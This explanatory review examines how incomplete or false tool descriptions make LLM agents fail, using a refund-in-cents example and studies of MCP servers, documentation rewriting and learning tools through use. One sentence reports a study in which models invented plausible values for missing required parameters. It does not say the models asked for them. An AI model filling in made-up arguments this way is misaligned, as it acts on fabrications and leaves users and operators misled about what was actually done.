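# LLM agents and unpredictable tools: how poorly documented interfaces cause failures

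## How an agent uses a tool, and what it needs to know

A large language model (LLM) agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action and receiving the result each time, until it stops. A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs a tool to look up an order, change a file or send money. A tool is a function outside the model that the agent can call by name with arguments. Application programming interfaces (APIs), databases, command shells and search engines can all serve as tools.

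An agent usually knows a tool only from its tool description, which consists of a short text and a list of parameters written in advance. The description may be incomplete, wrong or out of date, and some tools behave in ways that nobody can describe fully. The resulting failures differ from ordinary reasoning mistakes because a model can reason correctly from a bad description and still make a harmful call.

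### The tool-calling loop

*How tool use works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes the loop an agent follows when it uses a tool. Other providers' systems work in much the same way.

1. An application sends the model the user's request together with the descriptions of the available tools.
2. The model generates either an ordinary reply or a tool call, a short piece of structured text with the tool's name and the arguments.
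3. The harness, which is the software around the model, extracts the arguments and runs the function.
4. The harness adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
5. The model continues from there, with another call or with a final answer.

The model receives only a tool's schema and whatever the function returns. The schema is a machine-readable list of the tool's parameters, their types and which ones the call must include, along with descriptive text. The model doesn't run the function or receive its code. A few common tools, such as a command shell or a text editor, are a partial exception because Anthropic trained its models on thousands of successful runs with those exact schemas. It reports that the models call these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same job. Models have no such training for a company's own refund or booking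 tool, so they must rely almost entirely on the description to use it correctly.

Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OpaqueToolsBench*, put this formally. In their notation a tool $t_i$ has four parts: a name $n_i$, documentation $d_i$, parameters $p_i$ and an executable function $e_i$. In symbols:

$$t_i = \{n_i, d_i, p_i, e_i\}$$

Given a user's request $q$ and $k$ tools, the model $M$ produces a piece of text $s$ according to

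$$s \sim P_M\big(s \mid q, (n_1, d_1, p_1), \dots, (n_k, d_k, p_k)\big)$$

The function $e_i$ does not appear on the right-hand side. If $s$ contains a call, the harness computes the result $r_i = e_i(\text{args}_i)$, and the model continues with the call and $r_i$ added to its context. So if two tools have the same name, documentation and parameters, the model will make the same first call to either one (or draw it from the same distribution, since generation is partly random), no matter how different their functions are. The model can get evidence about what this particular function does only from results or from something else in the context.

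*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design in which the agent writes one program that calls several tools in a separate environment, and only the program's final result enters the model's context. This greatly reduces the text the model has to read, but the model won't see an odd intermediate value unless the program checks or prints it.

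### A refund that succeeds and is wrong

Suppose a shop gives its support agent a tool named `create_refund`. Its description is "Refund a charge", and its parameters are a charge identifier and a number called `amount`. The amount must be in cents, but the description omits this. When a customer returns a $25 item from a $60 order, the agent calls the tool with an amount of 25, which refunds 25 cents instead of $25.

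The call matches the schema, and the function runs and refunds the customer 25 cents. The tool returns a status of "succeeded", an amount of 25 and the currency "usd". The agent would expect the same result from a $25 refund, so the result gives it no reason to check the amount, and the agent tells the customer that $25 is on the way.

Real payment interfaces differ on this point. According to the reference pages of two payments companies, both titled *Create a refund*, Stripe's interface takes the amount as an integer in the currency's smallest unit, while Flutterwave's takes it in decimals, with a minimum of 0.01. Both companies document the unit, but problems arise when someone wraps such an interface as a tool for agents and leaves that line out.

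A more capable model may well remember that payment interfaces often count in cents, but this helps only if the tool it is using does too. Suppose the model sends 25 with probability $x$. It will be right with probability $x$ if the tool counts in dollars, and with probability at most $1 - x$ if an identically described tool counts in cents. Its average over the two tools is therefore at most one half. Reasoning about the description cannot raise that average, but other evidence can. For example, a careful agent might first look up the original charge, find 6000 recorded for a $60 purchase, and work out the unit from that.

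Built-in checks catch only some of these errors. Stripe's interface raises an error when a refund exceeds what is left on the charge. Under such a rule, an agent trying to refund $25 of a $60 charge gets an error if it sends 2500 to a tool that counts in dollars. If it sends 25 to a tool that counts in cents, the call succeeds and refunds only 25 cents. A schema that requires an integer can also expose the mistake by luck, because it rejects a refund of 24.50, but it accepts 25.

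In *Janus*, Arslan (2026) accidentally measured the effect of a missing unit. The experiment put fifty invented loan applications through a model that extracted the details and a model that recommended approval or refusal. For one run, Arslan deleted a sentence about the lending limit from the prompt, which was also the only sentence that said amounts were in euro cents. The model then declined 11 of 20 ordinary applications because the amount seemed inconsistent with the application's text, ten of them because it took cents for euros. With the unit restored and the limit still absent, it approved 18 of the 20 and declined none over the unit. The missing sentence came from the model's instructions rather than a tool description, but the model receives both as text in its context. Arslan tested only one mid-sized model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, mostly with one sample per application,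 so the results show that the mistake happens but not how often, especially for the strongest models. The loan applications also stated the amount in plain words, so the model could notice a mismatch, whereas the refund tool provides no second statement of the amount to compare.

### What a correct call depends on

In programming, a contract is everything a caller may rely on about a piece of software. Babu and Iyer (2026), in *Contract2Tool*, distinguish it from a schema, which describes how to call a tool. A contract describes when the tool is appropriate and what it changes. They write it as a set of preconditions, a set of effects, a risk label and an optional cost or delay. The use of preconditions and effects comes from classical AI planning, where programs have represented actions this way for decades. For example, a tool that updates a calendar needs an event identifier, produces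 a changed event, and carries a high-risk label because it modifies something outside the agent.

Bousetouane (2026), in *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone*, adds the handling of errors to what a model needs from a tool's description. An agent that acts on live systems also has to know whether it may safely repeat a call. For the refund tool the full list comes to this:

| What the caller needs to know | In the refund example |
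|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether the tool sends money back to the card or grants store credit |
| Meaning of the arguments | Whether 25 stands for 25 dollars or 25 cents |
| Preconditions | The charge must exist and must have money left on it |
| Side effects | At Stripe, giving "fraudulent" as the reason also puts the customer's card and email address on the shop's block lists |
| Meaning of errors | Whether a refusal means that the customer already has the money or that the identifier was wrong |
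| Delay | Whether "succeeded" means that the money has arrived or that the provider has accepted the request |
| Safety of repetition | A second identical partial refund pays out again, as long as enough remains on the charge |

A schema covers very little of this. It specifies the names and types of the arguments, and the harness can check a call against it, but the 25-cent refund passes that check. Babu and Iyer tried to recover some of the missing information automatically. They had Claude Opus 4.8 infer contracts from documentation and records of earlier runs, then used the contracts to show an agent only the tools that fit the current state of its task. The agent completed 98% of tasks, compared with 99% with the correct contracts. However, the 100 tools were synthetic, and the records came mainly from controlled, successful runs. A team with a new and badly documented tool does not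 have such records.

A human programmer given the same thin description has more ways to find out what the tool does. Before release, the programmer can refund one dollar in a test account and check the balance, ask the colleague who built the interface, or read the source code. The finished program then makes the same correct call every time, whereas an agent chooses its call afresh in each run, often against live data. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), a benchmark on duplicated actions, uses a system prompt that is fairly representative of unattended work. The tools act on live production systems, and the agent must not ask the user questions because the user is away. It may contact the on-call operator if it needs intervention, and it must list at the end any operations whose outcome it is unsure of.

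An agent may not ask for missing information even when it can. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites a 2024 study in which models tended to invent plausible values for missing required parameters instead of asking a clarifying question. The models in that study are several generations old, so the result doesn't show how current agents behave. How much an agent can find out also depends on the environment it works in. A coding agent with a shell can often read the source code or run a harmless trial, while a support agent with six payment tools and a waiting customer usually cannot.

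### Two kinds of opacity

A tool is opaque if the agent cannot learn from its description how the tool behaves or how to use it correctly. Hallinan and colleagues have a benchmark that tests whether agents can learn such tools by using them. They distinguish two sources of opacity.

Documentation opacity occurs when a tool could be described exactly but its description is missing or wrong. The refund tool is one example, and an unwritten company rule is another. Everyone in the finance department may know that a refund above $200 needs a ticket number in the notes field, and that the department reverses any such refund without one at the end of the month, even though nobody has written this down. One added sentence would fix this, provided that someone notices the gap.

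Intrinsic opacity affects tools that are too complex for even their makers to describe fully. A search engine may have a simple schema, with a string as its only argument, but its own engineers cannot predict how it will rank documents for an unusual query. Better documentation can give general guidance, but a caller still has to try queries and look at the results.

Many tools have some behavior that is easy to describe and some that isn't. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* gives an example from the launch of Claude's web search tool. Engineers noticed that Claude kept needlessly adding "2025" to its queries, which biased the results, and they corrected this by improving the tool's description. The search ranking was still hard to describe, but a few words could prevent this misuse of it.

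### Why agents meet so many badly described tools

Until recently, developers wrote the connection between an agent and each of its tools by hand, so the people who described a tool often knew which agent would call it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has made this less common. Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) defines it as an open protocol for connecting LLM applications with outside data sources and tools. An MCP server is a program that offers a list of tools, each with a name, a description and an input schema. Any compatible agent can request the list and call the tools on it. When the project released its latest version in July 2026, its announcement reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Downloads don't measure the number of users, but the figure indicates how common the arrangement has become.

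An agent may now have access to dozens of servers and hundreds of tools, many of them written by developers who have never seen the agent at work. Anthropic's engineers observe that developers often make the mistake of wrapping an existing interface as a tool whether or not it suits an agent. The interface's original documentation was written for programmers, who could test the interface and ask questions. Anthropic advises developers to describe a tool as they would to a new colleague, spelling out the query formats and specialist terms they take for granted. Some developers do this and others write a single line, and MCP transmits both kinds of description in the same format.

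The format has fields for only part of a contract. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a chapter of the standard, defines fields for the input and output schemas and for optional annotations, which can mark a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat with the same arguments, or able to reach external parties. Preconditions, delays and the meaning of errors have no field, so they reach the model in advance only if the tool's author includes them in the free text. According to a Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post, many servers ship without annotations. The standard's default is then to treat the tool as potentially destructive and unsafe to repeat, but agent software varies in how strictly it follows that rule. Even when annotations are present, the protocol does not guarantee that they match what the tool does, and agent software must distrust them unless they come from a trusted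 server.

Two provisions in MCP would not have prevented the refund error. MCP recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, but a supervisor who sees "amount: 25" in a confirmation box, next to a return worth $25, has every reason to approve it. MCP also lets a tool respond with a request for further input, which the application can put to the user, but nothing would have triggered such a request because the call included every input the tool required.

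### Three causes that look alike

An agent can fail at a task with tools for at least three reasons. The model may reason badly, for instance by refunding the wrong order even though it has the details of the right one. The tool may be down. The agent may also misunderstand a tool that is working as intended, for instance by not realizing that it expects amounts in cents. A stronger model helps with bad reasoning, and waiting or switching to another service helps with an outage. Correcting a misunderstanding requires better information about the tool, since trying the same call again repeats the mistake.

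Published counts of agent failures often don't separate these causes. *SING* (2026), a paper on how agents find tools, assigns each failed run to a single category, and its "Reasoning / Other" category includes forgotten instructions and premature stopping as well as timeouts and unavailable servers. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) better separates misusing tools and misreading their output from planning failures. But its class for tools "used incorrectly" includes both agents that ignored a clear description and agents that never had one, so the totals don't show how many failures a better description would have prevented.

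It can be just as hard to tell whether the model or the tool caused a single failure. *SHIELDA* (2025), a catalogue of failures in agent systems, describes a search tool for medical papers that was asked for papers from 2020 and returned papers from 2024 because of a misinterpreted date filter. The response was well formed and contained no error message. If the agent then cites those papers as work from 2020, the log will make the mistake look like careless reading by the model. To some extent it is, since the response may have included the dates.

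One practical way to tell ignorance from bad reasoning is to supply the missing fact and rerun the task with everything else unchanged. When Arslan did this with the loans, the refusals over the unit disappeared once the prompt mentioned euro cents, so most of what had looked like poor judgement was missing information. The method works only if somebody already knows which fact is missing. A person who knows the tool can usually supply a forgotten unit or an unwritten company rule, but there may be no sentence to add that would explain how a search engine ranks its results.

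## Missing and misleading documentation

The refund tool's description lacked one fact, the unit of the amount, and gaps of this kind are common. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DOCSCHISEL*, examined the documentation of 24,955 tools in 14 datasets that researchers use to build and test agents. They sorted the contents into 17 kinds of information and counted how many datasets provide each kind. These are the main ones:

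| Information | Datasets that provide it, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Tool name; what the tool does | 14 |
| Parameter names; parameter types | 13 |
| Meaning of each parameter | 12 |
| Which parameters the call must include | 10 |
| Meaning of the returned values | 5 |
| Usage examples | 4 |
| Default values | 3 |
| Guidance on when to use the tool; conditions or restrictions on a call | 2 |

With the common kinds of documentation, an agent can usually write a call in the right form, but it often has to guess whether the call is appropriate and what the result means. The count is by dataset, so a collection of 16,464 tools weighs as much as one of 13. Many of the datasets are research benchmarks, so the table doesn't show what companies give their own agents.

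Tools on real MCP servers have similar gaps. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 856 tools from 103 servers. Three language models graded each description from 1 to 5 on six components, such as purpose, usage guidelines and examples, and an average below 3 on any component counted as a defect. At least one defect appeared in 97.1% of the descriptions. About 90% did not state the tool's limitations, 84% did not explain its parameters properly, and 56% did not make its purpose clear. Servers run by companies scored no better than those run by volunteers. For example, PayPal's tool for creating invoices had the description "Creates PayPal Invoice Link."

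The 97.1% figure measures descriptions against a list of good practices, and not every departure from that list causes failures. Poor or missing examples count as a defect, but Hasan and colleagues later found that removing examples did not significantly affect agents' success.

A description can also be false. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 19,200 descriptions with the code behind them. They asked a language model whether each pair matched, asked it separately whether the pair conflicted, and used a further prompt to settle disagreements. They found inconsistencies in 9.93% of the pairs, most often because the code did less than described. In their examples, a file-search tool may be described as searching local and cloud files when it searches only local ones, or it may upload each query to a remote server when the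 description doesn't mention this. Together, the two studies suggest that nearly all descriptions omit something useful and that about one in ten misrepresents what the tool does.

*From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed classification of defects, based on a March 2025 snapshot of 10,831 MCP servers. The researchers had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, compare each tool's description with its code and list the problems. A program added each problem to an existing category if it resembled one, and otherwise created a new category. The researchers then matched the categories to established documentation standards and arrived at 18 types of defect under four headings: accuracy, functionality, completeness and conciseness.

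The most common defect was a repeated tool name, with 7,894 cases, or 73% of the servers. Many developers choose generic names such as `read_file`, which cause trouble only when an agent has two tools with the same name. Other defects are harmful even with a single server. The study counted 3,449 cases where the documentation gave the wrong meaning for a parameter, 3,093 where it didn't describe the returned value, and 773 where it didn't mention a side effect. One small and fairly old model made these judgements, so the counts are better read as rough proportions.

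Developers often leave the rules for parameters undocumented. *SPRING-5* (Huang, 2026), a benchmark for repairing tool documentation, cites a 2020 study by Zhong and colleagues of nine software libraries. Of the 5,334 parameters that had a rule, 86.2% had it only in the code, which an agent usually cannot read.

### How a gap becomes a failure

A poor description can affect which tool an agent chooses. Wang and colleagues varied the quality of the descriptions for ten types of server while keeping the code fixed. They used 1,000 requests, ranging from "Read file" to detailed instructions with a path and a reason. GPT-4o mini chose a tool for 17.8% of requests when the description made its function clear and 6.2% when it did not, a difference of 11.6 percentage points. Accuracy made a difference of 8.8 points, completeness 5.9 and conciseness 1.5.

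They then assembled ten groups of five real servers that did the same job, and rewrote one server's description in each group. The model chose the rewritten server 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from random choice. That 20% is a calculated baseline, and the model may have chosen the same servers more or less often than that before the rewrite, so the true gain could be larger or smaller. The researchers also gave every tool a random identifier, so the experiment did not test repeated names, the defect they had found most often.

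More importantly, the experiment did not measure whether the agent filled in the arguments correctly or finished the task after choosing a server. The five servers in a group were equivalent, so no choice among them was wrong. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that some edits to a description can drastically increase how often models use a tool, so a high selection rate may reflect persuasive wording.

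In one setting tested by Lu and colleagues, an agent using the best tool descriptions their method produced called exactly the right set of tools for 93.75% of requests but completed only 56.25%. So in at least 37.5% of requests, the agent called the right tools and still failed.

Some failures begin with a wrong argument. Hasan and colleagues give the example of a Yahoo Finance stock-price tool. Its description called for either a `period` parameter or "start and end", but didn't give the exact names of the start and end parameters or a date format. In their scenario, a user asks what happened around last March, and the agent uses `period` and downloads several years of prices. The answer may still be right, but it is slower and costs more. With another version of the server, which named the parameters `start_date` and `end_date` and specified the format, the agent requested only the dates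 it needed.

Omitting a formatting convention can do much more damage than that. In τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, the description of the order-lookup tool states that order identifiers begin with "#". Huang deleted only that sentence and its example. Huang's measure divides the number of tool calls by the number a correct solution needs, with a penalty of 25 calls for each wrong answer. The deletion raised the result from the ideal level to 17.4 times the ideal. Since the penalty for wrong answers dominates this measure, the agent was mostly failing the tasks.

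Sometimes an agent sends well-formed arguments but misses a precondition. The Yahoo Finance tool needs an end date later than the start date, so a request that starts and ends on 2 December 2020 returns an empty response. An agent that doesn't know the rule could report that no trading took place that day. Adding one sentence to the documentation would prevent this, and there is some evidence that such additions help. When Lu and colleagues added conditions of use to the documentation of office tools, the success rate of a GPT-4o agent rose in all three task areas they report, by between 0.75 and 11.25 points.

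An agent can call a tool correctly and still misread the result. The descriptions of nine of Huang's twenty test tools left out information about the output. Such a tool may return a valid number that measures something other than what the user asked for, and the agent passes it on. Across 2,644 sessions with all twenty defective descriptions, 54% of the wrong answers came without a rejected call, refusal or retry. These silent failures did not come mainly from the tools that Huang had designed to fail silently, which suggests that even a benchmark's designer can't easily predict which gaps will go unnoticed.

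### What one piece of information is worth

Lu and colleagues tested whether filling gaps in documentation reduces failures. They used WorkBench, a benchmark with 26 simulated office tools for tasks such as managing email and analyzing data, and changed one kind of information at a time while keeping everything else the same. If the documentation already contained that kind of information, they removed it. If not, they wrote it, using the tool's code and the known correct results.

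A single change raised or lowered the success rate by 6.34 percentage points on average. For a GPT-4o agent, only 6 of the 17 kinds of information affected success in the same direction across data analysis, email and calendar tasks. For instance, removing the tool's task area lowered success in all three, by 3.75 to 13.75 points. But marking which parameters were required raised success by 2.5 points in data analysis and lowered it by 5.61 points in email.

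The results also depended on the model. On the data analysis tasks, the effects of 12 of the 17 kinds differed in direction across GPT-4o, GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Removing the labels on optional parameters lowered the scores of GPT-4o and GLM-5 but raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score by 7.5 points. Some effects, including the effect of describing what the tool does, also reversed when a team of agents replaced a single agent.

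Some of these reversals are probably noise, since it is hard to see why a label on an optional parameter would help one model and harm another. Lu and colleagues describe repeated runs for their later experiments but not for this one. Huang measured noise by evaluating identical descriptions twice. The cost of the second evaluation was typically between 0.64 and 1.56 times that of the first, and about one comparison in eight looked like a win by chance. Huang used a different benchmark and measure, so we can't tell from those results how many of the twelve reversals are real.

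If even some of them are, the author of a public MCP server has a problem, because one description has to serve many models. None of the three models in this test was among the strongest of 2026, and stronger models may be less sensitive to such details. A team that controls its own agent can test a new description on that agent several times before adopting it.

### Rewriting descriptions from failed runs

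The best description seems to vary with the agent, so Lu and colleagues built a program, also called DocsChisel, that adapts the text to one agent at a time.

1. The agent attempts a set of tasks with known correct answers, and the program collects the failed runs.
2. A language model compares each failed run with the correct one and identifies which kinds of information may be responsible.
3. The model plans what to add, remove or refine. If the agent confused two similar tools, for example, it may sharpen the description of what each one does.
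4. The model writes a new description. It starts from the original each time, which reduces the risk that repeated rewriting will distort the meaning.
5. The agent runs the tasks again. The program keeps the new description as a candidate only if the agent does at least as well as before on a separate set of validation tasks.

The program also records which edits helped and which broke tasks that had previously worked, and uses these notes in later rounds. After five rounds, it selects the candidate with the highest success rate, or the shortest one if there is a tie.

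The researchers tested the program on 74 tools and held back 829 requests for the final evaluation. They report that success rose by 95.89% over the original documentation. This gain is relative, so a rise from 10% to just under 20% would count the same as one from 45% to 88%. The text gives absolute rates for only one setting, a GPT-4o agent doing data analysis. The agent completed 56.25% of tasks when Claude Haiku 4.5 had rewritten the descriptions, 35.63% when GLM-5 had, and 21.25% when GPT-4o had. The rates with the original documentation appear only in a chart.

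Even with the best of these descriptions, the agent failed at 44% of the tasks. Lu and colleagues attribute some of these failures to causes outside the documentation, such as badly planned tasks and incomplete requests. The same agent did more than twice as well with the best writer's descriptions as with the worst writer's.

A rewriting method can only add facts it can discover. Each of the twenty tools in Huang's benchmark has one planted defect, chosen so that a competent engineer would not guess the missing rule. Huang measured the share of extra calls that each method removed, where 100% would mean that the agent needed no more calls than a correct solution requires. Rewriting from the schema alone removed 1%. A single rewrite by a model that had read the transcripts of all the training runs removed 33%, and a version that also knew which answers were correct and had several rounds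 removed 58%. The schema did not contain the missing rule, so rephrasing it could hardly help, whereas the transcripts contained evidence of what the tool did.

This benchmark used newer models than most of the other studies did, two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, released in July 2026. The stronger model handled four of the twenty tools without repair, while the weaker had costs between 4 and 18.3 times the ideal on the same four. So a better model can overcome some bad documentation. Because Huang selected rules that are hard to guess, the other sixteen tools are weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool calling, 62% of the requests Huang held back needed no repair.

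DocsChisel takes about 13 minutes per tool and requires tasks with known answers and an environment where the agent can safely fail. A benchmark provides both the tasks and the environment. The owner of a live refund tool would first have to build a test copy and write the tasks, and might find the missing unit while doing so.

### Whether more text helps

Researchers first tried to improve tool documentation by shortening it. In *EASYTOOL*, Yuan, Song and colleagues (2024) identified inconsistent formats, redundant material and missing information as faults. They used ChatGPT to condense each tool's documentation into a short description in a standard format, and then to add an example of when to use each function and with what parameters. On ToolBench, a large collection of public web interfaces, this cut the average documentation from 2,530 tokens (the word fragments that models process)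 to 748. The success rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 15.0% to 52.8% for ChatGPT and from 46.0% to 70.0% for GPT-4.

The improvement probably came from the new examples as well as from brevity, because the examples supplied parameter values that the researchers had checked by running the tools. Later results are much less favorable. Huang cites a 2026 comparison by Guo and colleagues in which EasyTool's descriptions did worse than the original documentation on one benchmark. The schema-only method that removed 1% of the extra cost was Huang's own reimplementation of EasyTool. These results are consistent with each other if condensing helps when the necessary facts are present but hard to find, as they may be among 2,500 tokens of web addresses and identifiers. Condensing cannot help when the facts are missing, and it may delete ones the agent was using.

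Hasan and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to expand the tool descriptions in MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks, adding each tool's purpose, guidelines, limitations, parameter explanations and examples. Across four models, the success rate rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 18.18% to 29.44%, while GLM-4.5's rose only from 24.68% to 25.25%.

Agents also appeared to take more steps with the longer descriptions. The average number of steps per task rose by a median of 67.46%, and for GLM-4.5 it doubled, from 7.33 to 14.79. Each step requires another pass through the model, so this would add substantial computation. However, for three of the four models the researchers took the baseline from an earlier study instead of running it themselves, so differences between the two setups may account for part of the increase. They ran both versions only for Qwen3-Next,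 a smaller model, whose success rate rose from 15.58% to 21.21% while its average number of steps fell from 9.46 to 6.97. Its context window was too small for the full new descriptions, so it received a shorter version without parameter explanations or examples. The study therefore doesn't establish how many of the extra steps were due to the longer descriptions.

Similar caution applies to its finding that fuller descriptions made results worse in 16.67% of cases, or 4 of the 24 combinations of model and task area. In three of those four, the model solved one fewer task, such as four out of 19 instead of five. The largest drop, from 15 to 10 of 55 web-search tasks for GLM-4.5, coincided with a switch to a different search service.

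Hasan and colleagues also tried including only some of the components. On finance tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 67.5% with just the purpose and guidelines and 57.5% with the full text. On location tasks, the full text did better, at 31% against 20%. The finance difference was only four tasks and was not statistically significant, but the descriptions suggest a possible reason. The guidelines for the stock-price tool included an instruction to set the end date one day after the last day wanted, which is precise and hard to guess. The limitations section, also written by a model, included a remark about an unresolved contradiction in the tool's documentation, which the agent could not act on.

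Huang's tests with five or ten tools available at once provide stronger evidence that added text can hurt. Some machine-written descriptions led the agent to call the tool they described when it should have called another, which never happened with the defective originals or the handwritten descriptions. A rewrite that helps when a tool is tested alone may therefore cause errors when other tools are available, so a developer should test it with the full set the agent will have.

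Long tool descriptions can themselves cause problems when an agent has many tools. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) analyzed 399 pieces of user feedback about MCP. Some users reported that tools failed because their descriptions were too long, and that prompts had reached about 11,700 tokens, 40% of them MCP instructions. These are complaints rather than measurements of success. Models with larger context windows have more room for long descriptions, but users still pay for the tokens.

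The useful additions in these studies were mostly short and specific, such as a "#" before an order number or the exact name and format of a date parameter. DocsChisel's descriptions averaged 189 tokens, only 24% more than the originals. For the refund tool, a few words stating that `amount` is in cents would probably help more than several paragraphs of general guidance on refunds. For some tools, however, an agent can learn such facts only by using the tool.

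## Tools that must be learned by use

Even a careful developer can't always write down everything a tool does. In the blog post *When Tool Documentation Falls Short*, Samaya AI, a company that builds agents for financial research, gives examples of agents that follow a sensible procedure and still reach the wrong answer. A market-data tool appears to offer live prices but returns them with a one-hour delay. A filter in a search tool silently drops a relevant passage. Two tools return a company's "revenue", but one gives the figure the company reported and the other a standardized or restated one.

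The developers could have documented the price delay in a few words. The search filter is intrinsically opaque because its developers can't predict which passages it will wrongly drop. Hallinan and colleagues also classify complex simulations and tools that contain a language model as intrinsically opaque. The revenue figures cause errors only when the agent compares them, even if each description is accurate. Fifty tools form 1,225 pairs, and no developer will write a note on each pair.

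An agent could instead try such a tool, look at the results and keep notes for next time. In experiments so far, this has worked well for simple functions that return clear errors, but much less well for tools whose mistakes are hard to see.

### Three tests with hidden behavior

OpaqueToolsBench, which Hallinan and colleagues released in February 2026, tests learning through use in three settings. The researchers know what each tool does but hide this information from the agent. They can then compare how the agent performs when it has an opaque description, a description learned through use, or an accurate one.

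The function-calling setting has 150 simple tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, such as fetching the weather or computing the area of a polygon. Each task offers two to four functions. The researchers replaced the functions' names with labels such as `function_1` and deleted their documentation. They also made two easier versions, one that kept each function's description and one that kept its parameter names. The labels differ from task to task, so the agent can't reuse what it learned on earlier tasks.

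In the chess setting, the agent picks one of several identical-looking tools on each turn, and the tool's suggestion becomes the move. One version has four tools, each specializing in one phase of the game: the opening, middlegame, endgame or late endgame. Each tool suggests strong moves in its own phase and random legal moves in the others. The other version has three tools that run the same chess program at different strengths, with Elo ratings (the standard measure of chess skill) of 1200, 1800 and 2400.

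For the search setting, the researchers divided a fixed collection of documents among nine unlabelled search tools, each covering one domain, such as academic papers or news. The agent has to answer questions that can take dozens of searches. A second version adds a tenth tool that searches the whole collection.

### How ToolObserver learns

The researchers also built ToolObserver, a program that writes tool descriptions from an agent's own runs. DocsChisel works similarly from failed runs, but ToolObserver can start with no documentation.

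1. The agent attempts a set of training tasks with the current descriptions, and the program records every call, result and outcome.
2. A language model acting as editor reads the records in batches of ten. It also receives the correct answers or some other measure of success. For each batch, it works out which uses of a tool helped and proposes new descriptions.
3. The editor compares the proposals from all the batches. It keeps the patterns that recur and discards those that only one or two batches support, which are probably accidents.
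4. The agent attempts the tasks again with the merged descriptions, and the cycle repeats. The researchers ran up to three rounds for chess and search.

This is the offline mode, which requires training tasks that use the same tools as the later work. In chess, the agent learned from 200 positions before facing 1,800 new ones. During practice, a chess program evaluated the board after every ten moves to measure success. In search, the agent learned from 83 questions before facing 747 new ones.

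In function calling, the agent meets each function in only one task, so ToolObserver uses an online mode that never shows the correct answer. The agent attempts the task, and the editor revises the descriptions using only the returned values and error messages. They repeat this until the editor has nothing to change, or for at most ten rounds. The agent then makes its scored attempt. Starting from bare labels, GPT-5 needed an average of 3.4 rounds on the same task before that attempt.

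### What GPT-5 learned

The table gives GPT-5's scores. For function calling, the score is the share of tasks completed; for chess, the share of turns on which the agent picked the best tool; and for search, the share of correct answers. The last column is the learned score minus the opaque score, divided by the accurate score minus the opaque score.

| Setting | Opaque description | Learned description | Accurate description | Share of gap closed |
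|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling, parameters hidden | 0% | 86% | 95% | 91% |
| Chess, four specialists | 23.5% | 40.1% | 64.4% | 41% |
| Chess, three strengths | 24.9% | 29.1% | 100% | 6% |
| Search, nine tools | 18.1% | 21.9% | 22.5% | 86% |
| Search, ten tools | 21.8% | 22.1% | 27.8% | 5% |

The clearest success was in function calling. The agent started at zero because it kept calling the functions without arguments, and the learned descriptions specified which arguments to supply. Even when it started with only labels, it reached 80%.

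With the four chess specialists, the agent with opaque descriptions was in effect guessing, since random choice would pick the best tool about a quarter of the time. Learning helped a good deal, raising the agent's rating from 728 to 1020, compared with 1411 for accurate descriptions. With the three tools of different strengths, the agent chose the right one no more often than chance, a third of the time, even after learning. Hallinan and colleagues point out that this measure counts choosing the 1800-rated tool as a mistake even when that tool is strong enough to win. The agent's rating did rise, from 1572 to 1756, but with accurate descriptions it was 2341.

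In search with all ten tools, learning closed only 0.3 of a 6-point gap, or about two questions out of 747. The paper describes this as recovering "a significant portion of the performance gap", which the numbers don't support. Elsewhere, it dismisses as a probable accident a result of 7.1% against ToolObserver's 3.2% with the smaller GPT-5-mini. By that standard, the 0.3-point gain could also be an accident. The result with nine tools is more encouraging, since learning closed 3.8 of a 4.4-point gap, but GPT-5-mini showed the opposite pattern, gaining almost nothing with nine tools and 3.1 points with ten. The conference summary of Hallinan and colleagues' work is more cautious than the paper and concludes that most current agents show limited ability to adapt.

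Errors and omissions in the learned chess descriptions may explain what went wrong. The opening specialist plays well only while at least 26 pieces besides the kings remain on the board, but ToolObserver's description recommended it for "simplified positions, especially endgames", where it moves at random. The descriptions of the other three specialists matched them with roughly the right phase. For the three tools that differed in strength, the editor described the weakest as good at decisive tactics and the strongest as good at solid defense, without noting that one was much stronger than the other. The editor was instructed not to name other tools in the final merge, which may have made a ranking hard to express. An agent that later reads these descriptions cannot tell that the advice about the opening tool is false.

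The quality of the notes also depends on the editor. On function-calling tasks with several functions to choose from, replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini as editor lowered a GPT-5-mini agent's success rate from 62% to 54%, and a GPT-5 agent's from 64% to 62%. Notes can be useful without closely resembling the official documentation. When the tools began with only bare labels, the descriptions learned with GPT-5 were less similar in meaning to the official ones than those produced by Play2Prompt, an older method. Yet the agent completed 80% of tasks with the GPT-5 descriptions and 44% with Play2Prompt's.

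The researchers count the chess tools as intrinsically opaque, but two sentences are enough to describe what each one does. A benchmark needs a known answer like this to score the agent against. These results therefore mostly measure how well an agent recovers a fact that somebody could have written down, and they are weaker evidence about quirks that even a tool's maker doesn't know.

### Testing tools one at a time

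Earlier methods had the agent practice with each tool separately before any real work. In *LLMs in the Imaginarium* (2024), a model tries each new interface a fixed number of times and records its successes and failures, so that later trials can try something new. *From Exploration to Mastery* (Qu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents DRAFT, a method that uses feedback from a model's own trials to rewrite a tool's documentation.

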